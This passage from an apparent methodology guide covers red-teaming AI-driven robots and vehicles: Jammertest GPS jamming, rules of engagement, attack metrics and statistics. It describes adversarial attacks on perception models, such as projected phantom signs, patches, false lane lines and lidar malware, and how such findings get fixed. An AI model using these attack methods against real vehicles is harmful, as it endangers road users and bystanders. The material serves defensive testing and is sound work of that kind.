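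Norway is stricter about who can apply to transmit in the bands reserved for satellite navigation. The Norwegian Communications Authority's *Jammertest 2022* (2023) explains that transmitting in these bands is illegal. Only the armed forces and the police can receive exceptions, and they still need a frequency licence from the authority. A private company therefore can't run its own outdoor jamming test, but it can bring its equipment to a test where the state does the transmitting.

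### Jammertest

Jammertest is an annual week of jamming and spoofing around Bleik, a village on the island of Andøya in northern Norway. It grew out of a small pilot in 2021. The organisers' paper, *Jammertest* (2026), says the site was chosen because mountains to the east shield the mainland and the nearest neighbour across the sea to the west is the island of Jan Mayen, about 1,000 km away. Holding many tests in one week also reduces the total disruption.

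The Norwegian Communications Authority, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) and the national metrology service operate the transmitters. The communications authority also monitors the spectrum, and the Public Roads Administration leads the event and manages safety. In 2022, FFI held the frequency licence and delegated its authority to staff from other organisers when its own staff were absent.

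There are four test areas: one for powerful transmitters, one for small jammers, one for vehicle convoys, and a working airport where planes and helicopters practise instrument approaches under jamming. In September 2025, 360 engineers from 120 companies and 21 countries took part, according to FFI's *The invisible war*. A Finnish team drove a car full of transmitters in a convoy with carmakers' vehicles and tried to disable their navigation.

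Participants receive a catalogue of tests and a schedule, which ran to 70 pages in 2025. They must attend daily safety briefings. A local FM radio station announces when each transmission starts and stops, and first-aid staff are on duty around the clock. The organisers' paper gives less detail about warnings to pilots, but Avinor, which runs most of Norway's airports, joined as a partner in 2025. Slides in ESA's *Jammertest 2023* (2023) show that FFI simulated the jamming's reach for that year's event, both just above the ground and at 40,000 feet. Aviation authorities need such maps to decide which airspace a warning should cover.

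The effects of spoofing vary widely between receivers. In one test in 2025, one of four receivers showed a track heading out to sea, two gave positions on a mountain and in a marsh, and the fourth showed no movement. A visitor's phone correctly showed that it was at rest, while the same visitor's fitness watch recorded a run across the sea at 2 minutes 30 seconds per kilometre.

The 2022 report is more useful to a red team because it describes how receivers fail. Some could use several satellite systems but still depended so heavily on GPS that false GPS signals alone could spoof them. Others kept reporting a position under jamming when they should have stopped, with errors that could reach tens of kilometres. A tester could easily mistake these errors for successful spoofing. Many protections worked before and during an attack but not as the interference began or ended.

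Jammertest can't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. The organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses, so public results depend on what companies choose to publish. In ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, Tomas Levin, who heads the event, explains that the organisers also aim to knock out every receiver at least once during the week, so a failure there may have required far more power than a thief or vandal would have.

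It also differs from a red team exercise because participants know the schedule. A company could use the week to test its receiver against documented signals, then give the results to a red team to plan a less predictable attack. If the company returns the next year, it can check whether a fix worked against the same interference.

### The search for sites and people

American drone companies have had fewer such opportunities. In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, held a four-day trial in Alaska with simulated attacks on drones' navigation and control links. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that most of the five companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Several struggled at first to hold targets and follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because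 their technology was immature. A team must first fly the same route without jamming to tell these causes apart.

That summer, the unit set up a group to improve access to test ranges. One of its first tasks was to identify the rules that limit access. A test that interferes with GPS or communications may have to comply with the Pentagon's spectrum policies and satisfy the FAA and the FCC, so a small company may spend longer arranging a jamming test than running it.

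A red team's needs are harder to meet. In his March 2025 slides, Bastian listed four gaps in the Defense Department's preparations for AI red-teaming. It had no test ground where a team could combine cyber, physical and digital attacks, and no adequate tools. It lacked procedures based on real operations for carrying out a chain of attacks on AI, and none of its organisations had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams. Bastian was presenting a programme meant to fill these gaps, so he had a reason to emphasise them. His list is still plausible, because existing jamming ranges were not designed for tests in which a team also poisons a model's training data or places patterns beside a track.

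A Pentagon directive of 27 May 2025 also cut the civilian staff of DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, from 118 to 30 and ended the office's contractor support (Jones, 2025, *After DOT&E*). This was less than six months after the office's new manuals on electromagnetic threats and AI took effect.

Jones thinks the cut to DOT&E could allow faster, continuous testing and give the military services more responsibility, but he acknowledges that it is unclear whether such a drastic restructuring was the best method. He also cites a 2015 study by Congress's audit office, which found that serious disputes between DOT&E and weapons programmes were rare and usually caused only modest delays. That weakens the argument that oversight was the main obstacle to speed. Testing attacks on perception requires specialists in radio, optics and machine learning, and a much smaller office will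 find it harder to employ all three.

Private companies can sometimes turn to a national laboratory for testing. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that Idaho National Laboratory was examining Chinese-made lidars for cybersecurity weaknesses, with funding from one or more electric or autonomous vehicle companies. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and the laboratory declined to discuss the project (Gil, 2026, *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks*). American officials and lawmakers worry that the sensors could send data to China or let someone disable vehicles remotely. These concerns are mainly about software and network access. A lidar could pass a cybersecurity review and still accept false laser pulses, so a carmaker would need to test for both kinds of weakness.

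### A checklist for the rules of engagement

The rules of engagement define in writing what a red team may do, where and when it may do it, and under what conditions it must stop. For a test with live transmissions, they should cover at least the following.

- Set a maximum power for every transmitter and laser, and mark the permitted area on a map, including the airspace above it. Name the person who holds each permission. Start at low power and measure the signal at the boundary before increasing it.
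- Agree on a stop signal that anyone can use, including people outside the team. In the United States, pilots can say "stop buzzer" to air traffic control when a GPS test endangers a flight. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that jamming continued during earlier emergencies because controllers did not connect them with the test. The team should therefore rehearse the signal with everyone who might have to pass it on. The U.S. Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 16575.1* lets its navigation centre call for a halt if a test harms search and rescue, or if losing GPS would endanger a ship such as a gas carrier approaching harbour.
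- Have someone other than the attackers monitor the spectrum, with authority to end the run. This person looks for transmissions outside the permitted band or area, and for outside interference that could spoil the result.
- Stop if a bystander enters the area, the safety driver is not ready, or the team loses contact with the driver or the transmitter.
- Record the attack, the sensors' raw output and the machine's movements on a common clock. If two logs differ by half a second, a car travelling at 60 km/h will be about 8 metres from where the team thinks it was. The clock must not depend on the satellite signals under attack, because simple time servers at Jammertest 2022 accepted whatever false time they received. Log every departure from the schedule as well.
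- After each run, switch off the attack and repeat a short test without it before starting the next. Some receivers at Jammertest 2022 recovered almost at once, others took minutes, and some needed a restart. One was still drifting upwards several hours after the spoofing ended. Record the recovery time as a result, and restart any machine that has not returned to normal, so that damage from one run does not count as the effect of the next.

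## Measuring an attack and a red team

Suppose a lamp at the kerb shines into a delivery robot's camera. Testers can measure how much the image changes, whether the model misses a pedestrian, whether the robot brakes late, and whether it completes the delivery. An attack often succeeds by one of these measures and fails by another, and each measure supports different decisions.

| What the team measures | Example | Decisions it can support |
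|---|---|---|
| Change in the sensor reading | The pedestrian's contrast with the background falls by half | Choosing a sensor, adding a filter or shielding, asking the supplier for a fix |
| Model error | The detector misses the pedestrian in 40% of frames | Choosing between models, retraining one |
| Change in the machine's behaviour | The robot brakes 2 metres later than usual | Changing the fusion or planning rules, lowering the speed limit, narrowing the operating conditions |
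| Mission loss | One delivery in ten fails | Deciding whether to deploy, what to spend on defences and which weakness to fix first |

Researchers have mostly measured only model error. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 survey, found that 90.5% of the studies it reviewed measured effects on a single AI component, while only 16 of 63 measured how the vehicle drove. According to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), researchers had judged all earlier attacks that hid stop signs by the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. Those attacks included the three that later mostly failed on production cars.

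Model error is still worth measuring because the tests are inexpensive and a team can collect thousands of results in a day. But it is a poor target for developers. The Department of Defense's 2025 testing guidebook describes a chemical-attack detector whose makers are paid for catching every attack. Training then penalises misses so heavily that false alarms may make the detector unusable. Similarly, a company that rewarded its developers only for detecting pedestrians while the system is under attack could end up with a robot that mistakes shadows for pedestrians and stops.

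Measures of behaviour can also mislead. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) defines a collision rate as the share of successfully planned journeys that end in a collision. Suppose the planner normally finds a path in 95 of 100 scenes and 5 of those paths end in a collision, a rate of 5.3%. Under attack, it finds a path in only 50 scenes, and 2 end in a collision. The collision rate improves to 4%, but the study's safe-driving rate, which counts collision-free paths as a share of all scenes, drops from 90% to 48%.

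Combining different failures in one figure also hides information. *ControlLoc* (2024) describes an attack that makes a car's tracker misplace another vehicle. In a simulator running Apollo, the attack caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs on average, and neither happened without it. This is good evidence that the attack changes the car's behaviour, but an owner would want collisions and unnecessary stops counted separately because they call for different fixes.

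Mission loss matters most to the owner and is the hardest to trace to a cause. If the groceries don't arrive, the camera, the planner or a slow remote operator could be responsible, so the team should record all four measurements in the same run. The team still can't learn from the test how many thieves will try the attack, and the company has to estimate that separately before it can price the risk.

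### SABER's score for a red team

DARPA's SABER programme measures its red team with a single number. Bastian's solicitation defines it as

effectiveness = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the attack slows it to 16 km/h, P is 0.8. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θP, θT and θC set how much each quantity matters, and they sum to one. Smaller values of P, T and C are better for the attacker, and a higher score means a more effective red team.

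DARPA's targets are a score 10% above the first experiment's baseline in month three, 20% above it in month six and 40% above it in month nine. The table shows the calculation for some cases, with invented weights of 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost.

| Attack | P | T | C | Score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.47 | |
| More damaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | +36% |
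| Quicker and cheaper | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 | +36% |
| Useless, but instant and free | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | +13% |

An attack that halves the vehicle's speed gets the same score as one that still slows it by only a fifth but costs a tenth as much. With these weights, a team could even reach the 40% target without doing more damage, because the baseline attack would score 2.08 if it took no time and cost nothing. In the last row, doing nothing beats the baseline and meets the month-three target, which is absurd but follows from the formula.

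In DARPA's defence, an attack that becomes much cheaper is more dangerous, because more enemies can afford it. The solicitation also says the metric is meant to bring out a range of trade-offs, and Bastian's slides plot performance, time and cost on separate axes. But the score alone doesn't distinguish a more damaging attack, which may call for a change to the vehicle, from a cheaper one, which may only change which enemies the owner has to worry about. An owner who borrows the formula should report P, T and C beside the score, and score only attacks that do some minimum amount of damage.

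How time and cost are scaled affects the score as much as the weights do. An attack that takes five days has a T of 0.5 if the maximum is ten days, but 0.05 if the maximum is a hundred. Making the same change to the cost scale would raise the score from 1.47 to 2.00 for the same attack. DARPA planned to set the scales after each baseline experiment, which is reasonable as long as nobody changes them afterwards.

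DARPA told bidders that research and development costs would affect the score and that it would measure computing resources. An owner would also have to decide how to count an attack that costs £3,000 to design and £20 to repeat. DARPA planned to experiment with how easily defenders could notice an attack, but the formula has no term for that.

The performance ratio P averages over runs, so it can be the same for a consistent slowdown and an occasional complete failure. A vehicle that drives 20% slower on every run has a P of 0.8, and so does one that drives normally on four runs out of five and never starts moving on the fifth.

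The solicitation and the slides also differ on how to measure drone performance under attack. Suppose drones normally complete 90% of their missions, and that one attack cuts this to 45% and a stronger one to 20%. Under the solicitation's definition, P is 0.5 for the weaker attack and 0.22 for the stronger. With T and C at 0.5, the attacks score 2.0 and 3.0, so the stronger one scores higher, as it should. But the slides use the mission failure rate under attack, which is 55% for the weaker attack and 80% for the stronger. Dividing those by 90% gives P values of 0.61 and 0.89 and scores of 1.76 and 1.36, so the stronger attack scores lower. The slides probably describe what the red team tries to increase rather than the input to the formula. Anyone who copies the metric should use the solicitation's version.

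### Runs without the attack

A machine that fails under attack might have failed anyway. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, correct for this with a measure they call attack gain:

attack gain = failure rate with the attack − failure rate without it

If a car misses a stop sign in 30% of runs with a sticker on it and in 25% without, the sticker accounts for 5 percentage points. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of patterns printed around the edges of traffic signs, was stricter. It first confirmed that all four of its models recognised every clean sign from the same camera positions, which made any later failure easier to attribute to the pattern.

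The runs without the attack should match the runs with it in route, speed, light and weather. Some should include a harmless stand-in, such as an ordinary poster the same size as the adversarial patch, to show whether any large bright object would have the same effect.

The order of the runs matters because conditions drift. If the team does all its normal runs in the morning and all its attacks in the afternoon, a lower sun or a warmer sensor could explain any difference in the results. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which compares ways of training robot arms, the testers addressed this problem by running every version of the software from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next. The operator didn't know which version was running. A red team can do the same with runs that use the attack, a stand-in or neither.

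*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example of how to report such a test. The task was to put an energy bar on a tray. An evaluator who had trained neither of the two control programs ran each one twice from ten starting positions, using an overlaid image to put the objects back in the same places. The paper defines success exactly and notes that knocking into other objects did not count as failure.

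Papers often don't say how many trials a success rate is based on. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 studies of robot hands and found that only 70 gave this number. Of the 98 that stated a criterion for success, no two used the same one.

### Blind scoring

Someone has to decide whether a hesitation at the kerb counts as a success for the attacker, and people who know that the lamp was on may be generous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of scoring errors. They developed it for attacks on chatbots, but it applies to any test in which each run either succeeds or fails:

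measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here h is the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and f is the share of failures that the scorer wrongly marks as successes. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 20% and h is 95%. If f is 10%, the measured rate is 27%. If knowing about the lamp makes the scorer more suspicious and f rises to 30%, the measured rate is 43%, more than double the true rate.

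Whoever scores the runs should work from recordings that don't reveal whether an attack took place. With light attacks this rules out the camera's video, but a plot of the robot's speed and position is often enough. The team should write down the scoring criterion beforehand, such as the robot standing still for five minutes, and have two people score some of the runs independently.

The team also has to say how many attempts it allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one chatbot attack got a single try at each request and another got 392. A method with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. An attack on the delivery robot that works 5% of the time has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. The company needs the 5% figure to compare attacks and the 79% figure to judge the risk from thieves who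 can keep trying.

### Varying the conditions

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that physical tests of adversarial patches are often unsystematic. It lists the factors that affect how well a patch hides a person: the person's pose and clothing, the scene, the lighting, and the patch's position, size and angle. The study controlled these factors by using life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with adjustable lighting.

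Yuan and Zhang's measurements show how much viewing angle and distance matter. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, and photographed each from about 300 positions. Within a metre, the patches fooled an image classifier 63% of the time from almost straight ahead, 30% of the time from 15 to 45 degrees to the side, and 0.2% of the time from beyond 45 degrees. But between 1 and 3 metres, they worked 67% of the time from beyond 45 degrees, so a team that varied only the angle or only the distance would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

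They also tested the common shortcut of digitally warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the scene. Over all positions, it predicted a success rate of 52%, not far from the measured 45%. That average hid a large error for close views from wide angles, where the shortcut predicted 60% and the measured rate was 0.2%.

The time needed to test every combination of conditions grows quickly. Three distances, two levels of light and two kinds of weather make 12 conditions. Testing each with and without the attack, ten times, takes 240 runs. If a run takes 15 minutes, including the check that the machine has recovered, the tests take 60 hours, or most of a week on site, not counting any time spent waiting for rain.

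Engineers reduce the number of tests with a designed experiment, testing a chosen subset of combinations and using statistics to estimate the rest. According to Bastian's slides, SABER will work this way. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends such designs for measuring average performance but warns against relying on them for the worst case. The estimates rely on behaviour changing smoothly between the tested points, but a learned model's behaviour can change abruptly. To find the worst case, the guidebook suggests red-teaming in which each result determines the next test. The report should keep the two kinds of run separate, because a team that hunts for failures will find more of them than average performance would suggest.

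### What ten or thirty runs can show

If an attack succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, its true success rate could easily be 60% or 90%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses for robot tasks with 30 attempts each:

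interval = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, recommends this interval or an exact one when the rate is close to 0 or 1, where the simpler textbook formula is unreliable.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 successes in 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
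| 0 successes in 3 | 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 0 successes in 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 0 successes in 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |

A team can learn from ten runs that an attack is a serious problem, but not whether it works half the time or nearly always. Estimating the success rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 runs.

Failures are harder to interpret. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row, and one that works 5% of the time has a 21% chance. To rule out rates above 1%, a team would need about 300 runs without a success. Few red teams can do that many on a track, so they should usually report "the attack works less than about one time in ten" instead of "the attack did not work".

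Comparing two small samples is harder still. Suppose a car hits the dummy in 8 of 10 runs under attack and in 3 of 10 without it. If the attack had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

SABER's targets have the same problem if its experiments include only a few missions. Suppose drones complete 9 of 10 missions normally and 7 of 10 under attack. With the weights used above and T and C at 0.5, the red team scores 1.50. If the drones complete 5 of 10 under attack the next time, the score rises 25% to 1.88, which beats the month-six target. An unchanged attack could easily produce both results, because they differ by only two missions.

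### What counts as a separate run

The formula assumes that runs are independent. Five hundred frames from one drive are not 500 runs, because the light, the aim and the sensor hardly change between them. *Physical AI* likewise notes that a robot's attempt with 1,000 steps is still one trial.

In the traffic-sign tests on production cars, 6 of 90 runs succeeded, but the three runs of each combination always gave the same result, so the repeats added almost no information. Treating the result as 2 successes in 30 gives a confidence interval of 2% to 21%, compared with 3% to 14% if all 90 runs are counted. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because the 30 combinations shared only four cars.

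For the same reason, a team should test several units of each sensor. Two gyroscopes of the same model may resonate at slightly different frequencies, and two lidars may differ in alignment or wear. If a team makes m runs on each unit, the number of independent runs that its data are worth is roughly

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results from one unit are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different units) to 1 (identical). With 30 runs spread over three units and a ρ of 0.5, the data are worth only about 5 independent runs. Spreading the same 30 runs over ten units would make them worth 15. Buying more sensors may therefore improve the estimate more than spending another day at the track.

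### Attacks the team did not try

An upper limit of 11% after 30 failures applies only to the attack that was tested, under the conditions of the test. An attacker could still have a higher chance of success, because the limit is calculated as if each run were a random draw from a fixed set of possibilities, while an attacker chooses what to do and can pick something the team never thought of. More runs of the same attack would narrow the interval but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about attacks the team hasn't tried.

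*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes one set of patterned clothes that defeated several defences for person detectors. Most earlier physical tests of such patterns showed the wearer only from the front, and earlier experiments used a distance of 4 metres. A defence could have passed hundreds of those tests and still failed against the new clothes.

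A successful attack is easier to generalise from than a failed one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming is an existence proof, which shows that a system failure is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens. If a lamp makes the robot drive off the kerb once, and the robot never does so in matched runs without the lamp, the company has something to investigate even though the rate is unknown.

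Choosing the best of many attacks creates the opposite error. Suppose a team tries 20 attacks ten times each, and each attack really works half the time. There is a 68% chance that at least one will succeed eight or more times, and the team will be tempted to report that it works 80% of the time. The team should test the best attack again, on new days and with different sensor units, and report only the new results.

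## How this differs from software red-teaming, and how findings get fixed

The delivery company may already pay one red team to break into its servers and another to try hostile prompts on its customer-service chatbot. Both teams would need different equipment, permissions and skills to test the robots' cameras. The table compares typical engagements, though every row has exceptions.

| | Physical and spectrum attacks | Network intrusion | Prompting a language model |
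|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Light, radio, sound or an object that a sensor picks up | A software flaw, a stolen password, a deceived employee | Text, images or documents that the model reads |
| Access needed | Closeness or a line of sight, and often a copy of the sensor to practise on | A connection to the network, or a way to get one | Often just an ordinary account |
| Repeatability | Varies with distance, weather, light and the individual sensor | Usually high against the same version and settings | Answers vary, but retrying is easy |
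| Cost of another attempt | Site time for several people | Usually little once the attack exists | A small computing charge |
| Scale | Usually one machine, or those within range | Potentially every machine with the same flaw | Potentially every product built on the same model |
| Traces left | Often only a believable sensor reading | Often logins, network traffic or altered files | The conversation, if the company keeps it |
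| Legal limits | Rules on radio, lasers, aviation and roads, besides the owner's consent | Computer-misuse law, and consent from the owner and any outside host | The provider's terms, and laws on some kinds of content |
| Team skills | Optics, radio, electronics, machine learning, test driving | Software, networks, deception | Language, machine learning, knowledge of the harm in question |
| Success | The machine does the wrong thing | The team reaches data or controls that the owner meant to protect | The model produces forbidden output, leaks data or misuses a tool |

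The last row depends on who pays the bounty. Google's (2023) bug-bounty rules for AI products accepted reports of attacks that extract sensitive training data. They excluded reports of jailbreaks that only produce bad content in the attacker's own session, and sent those to a separate reporting channel.

### An attack without an intrusion

An attacker with a projector or a billboard never enters the system, so there is no intruder for network defenders to find. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They report that the sign appeared for 125 milliseconds, about four frames at 30 frames a second, but a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) gives 420 milliseconds.

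The camera recorded a stop sign, the model recognised it and the car stopped, so no component malfunctioned. A log that stores only detected objects and commands would show a normal stop at a stop sign. The owner needs the raw images to investigate, so a machine should temporarily keep about the last minute of sensor data and save it permanently whenever the machine brakes hard or its sensors disagree.

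The researchers reported the problem to Mobileye, whose driver-assistance camera had also accepted phantom signs. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the researchers said Mobileye had found "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", because the system had detected an image of a sign and accepted it. That is a fair description of the software, but it doesn't help a driver whose car has stopped in traffic.

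### Site time, hardware and scale

A team testing a chatbot can send a thousand prompts in an afternoon, but each physical attempt needs people on site. For the road tests in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the team obtained special permission to use closed roads in an industrial park. One person operated the vehicle, another watched for pedestrians and traffic while holding a remote emergency brake, and a third managed the attack. If each run took 15 minutes, a thousand runs would take 250 hours on site, or 750 hours of labour for the three people.

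Physical results also transfer poorly from one machine to another, whereas a software exploit usually works on every copy with the same version and settings. Wang and colleagues tested stickers on four production cars and fooled only one. They estimated that the four cars represented at least 33.2% of the traffic-sign systems sold in the United States in 2023. A report on a physical attack therefore has to name the hardware as well as the software version.

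A software flaw can affect a whole fleet. *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026) examined a safety recall of brake-controller software involving three carmakers. Its proof of concept confirms that an attacker could run code on an unpatched controller, and the updated software had gone out to about 310,000 units. Every delivery robot of one model may also share a weakness to a flashing lamp, but exploiting it requires someone with a lamp beside each robot.

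Some attacks avoid that limit. A jammer affects every receiver in range. *Phantom of the ADAS* suggests hacking an internet-connected roadside billboard, which would let an attacker show a false sign to every passing car without going near the road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who tampers with advertisements at the printing house, so that a driver-assistance camera reads the finished posters as traffic signs. The billboard and poster attacks both start with a conventional intrusion outside the car, which a red team would miss if its scope covered only the vehicle.

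### Digital and projected attacks on the same small vehicle

Researchers rarely test software and physical attacks side by side. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested both on two small research vehicles that use a camera to follow a track. They ran each attack ten times, and each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack.

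Two of the attacks used standard ways of perturbing an image, FGSM and PGD. FGSM changes all the pixels once, in the direction that most increases the model's error. PGD repeats this in small steps, ten in this case. Other attacks corrupted the camera stream, altered the steering command, or delayed and dropped frames. In the phantom attack, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track.

The steering figures below are average differences from normal steering, plus or minus the standard deviation, in the control software's own units.

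| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | | |
| FGSM | 0.272 ± 0.113 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 ± 0.163 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Noise added to the camera stream | 0.196 ± 0.048 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Synthetic images in place of real ones | 0.342 ± 0.072 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Altered steering command | 0.723 ± 0.708 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
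| Delayed frames | 0.067 ± 0.029 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 ± 0.056 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 ± 0.125 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

The projected lines disturbed the steering about as much as FGSM did, but the attacker didn't need the model's weights or access to the vehicle's software, both of which the FGSM attacker had. The projection also put no extra load on the computer. A monitor that tracks processing time and frame rate would probably detect PGD or delayed frames but miss the false lines.

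The ranking of the attacks is less certain than the table makes it look. Altering the steering command had the largest average effect, but the effect varied so much between runs that Nguyen and colleagues did not mark it as statistically significant. They marked every other attack's effect on steering as significant. Some of their confidence intervals also look too narrow. For the projection, they give 0.226 to 0.322, but ten runs with its standard deviation imply about 0.18 to 0.36.

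The low test speed probably made the vehicle look better at coping with lost frames. At 2 metres per second, the top of the test range, a vehicle that loses three-quarters of its 30 frames a second moves 27 cm between frames, while a car at 50 km/h would move almost 2 metres.

The researchers imitated the network attacks within the vehicle's own software. The vehicle had one camera, no sensor fusion and no defences, and the researchers did not measure whether it left its lane. All the figures come from one of the two vehicles. The other was 18% more susceptible to altered steering commands, so hardware affected the results of a software attack too.

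### What carries over from software red-teaming

A company that runs software red teams can reuse much of the planning. The team still works towards an adversary's goal, states what it knows and can access, and builds an attack in stages. Some of those stages can be in software and others in the electromagnetic spectrum. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studied malware that stays inactive in a lidar until a modulated signal triggers it. Someone has to plant the malware beforehand, for example in the supply chain, so a network team and a spectrum team working separately could each test only half of the attack.

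The lidar maker Ouster supplied the sensors, and its engineers helped put the malware into a test version of the firmware. The experiment is therefore evidence of what a compromised lidar could do, not of a flaw in the lidars Ouster sells. It's also a good model for cooperation, because outsiders would have struggled to modify the firmware alone.

Reporting needs more adaptation. Software teams often grade findings on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10, and officials also apply it to radio attacks. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists scores for two flaws in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One flaw, scored 6.0, allows false radio signals to put fake aircraft on a cockpit display, which may trigger unwanted instructions to the pilots. The other, scored 7.1, allows an attacker who imitates a ground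 station to switch off the system's instructions to pilots on some aircraft.

CVSS was designed for computers. It classifies attacks by whether they need network access, local access or physical contact, and an attack using a lamp 20 metres away doesn't fit any of these well. So the report should give the test conditions beside the score and include the raw recordings, because a supplier will want to reproduce the fault before redesigning anything. When Jin and colleagues told product-security teams about the radio interference that disrupted lidars, they included the experimental steps and suggested some mitigations.

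### Five ways to deal with a finding

Suppose the red team finds that a flashing light at night makes the robot's camera model lose track of a parked van. The company can respond in five broad ways, and may combine them.

A software check is usually the first fix to try. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how emergency-vehicle lights disrupt car detection by running public detection models on footage from a Tesla's front camera. The models' confidence that they had detected a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, dropping below 0.4 in three models. Four existing glare-removal methods improved the image but didn't help detection much, and they were too slow for driving.

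Their own repair keeps the original detector and adds a second branch. A neural network removes the glare from a copy of the picture, a retrained detector examines the result, and a final step combines both sets of detections. On two models, this raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33, while running at 30 to 50 frames a second. The tests used online videos of emergency vehicles, so the company would still have to test the repair on its own camera. It should also expect attackers to adapt. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) calls work on perception defences a game of cat and mouse, because most defences rely on probabilities and few come with any proof of security.

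Changing the fusion rule can help when one sensor has too much influence. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks on the camera alone did little harm to a camera-lidar system because it relied heavily on the lidar for distance, while attacks on the lidar were far more dangerous. The researchers added a monitor that detects disagreement between the sensors, which cut the success rate of attacks that create false objects to under 20%. They also built one set of object tracks from the lidar's detections and another from the camera's own distance estimates, then combined the two. This lowered the rate of safety-critical incidents to under 5% across all their attacks.

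Those figures come from simulation and recorded data, and the attacker tampered with the lidar's data from inside the sensor. A laser attack faces different limits, so the rule needs a separate test against laser attacks. It also needs ordinary driving tests, since a system that relies less on the lidar may respond later to a real obstacle that the camera misses.

If the sensor destroys the information before software receives it, new hardware may be the only full fix. CISA lists two remedies for the flaw that disables an aircraft's collision-avoidance instructions: installing a newer collision-avoidance system, or upgrading the transponder (the radio that answers other aircraft) to a later standard.

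Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest measure, because the company doesn't have to wait for a supplier. Feldman and colleagues found the effect mainly in the dark, so the robots could stop working after sunset, or slow down whenever flashing lights are in view. Stopping after sunset would reduce deliveries, while slowing for flashing lights could give the thieves a new attack, since they could then slow any robot they chose with a cheap flashing lamp.

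The company can also accept the risk. CISA knew of no mitigation for the fake aircraft, and concluded that attackers were unlikely to exploit either flaw outside a laboratory because both require very specific conditions. A company that accepts a risk should record who made the decision, on what evidence, and what would reopen it, such as a cheaper attack or a first incident, so that others can tell the risk wasn't simply forgotten.

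### Why hardware flaws outlive software patches

A company can copy a software fix to every machine at almost no cost per copy, though testing and distribution still take work. A hardware fix requires making a part, fitting it to each machine and perhaps recertifying the machine. If the delivery company replaces a fifth of its robots each year, oldest first, some robots will carry the old camera for almost five years after the new one is ready.

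Fixes can take a long time when the flaw lies in a shared standard, as with American freight trains. A radio link carries brake commands from the front of the train to a device at the rear without proper authentication. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that an attacker could send false commands and stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Although this is a command link, the repair problem is similar to that of a perception sensor, because the receiver accepts a radio signal it can't verify.

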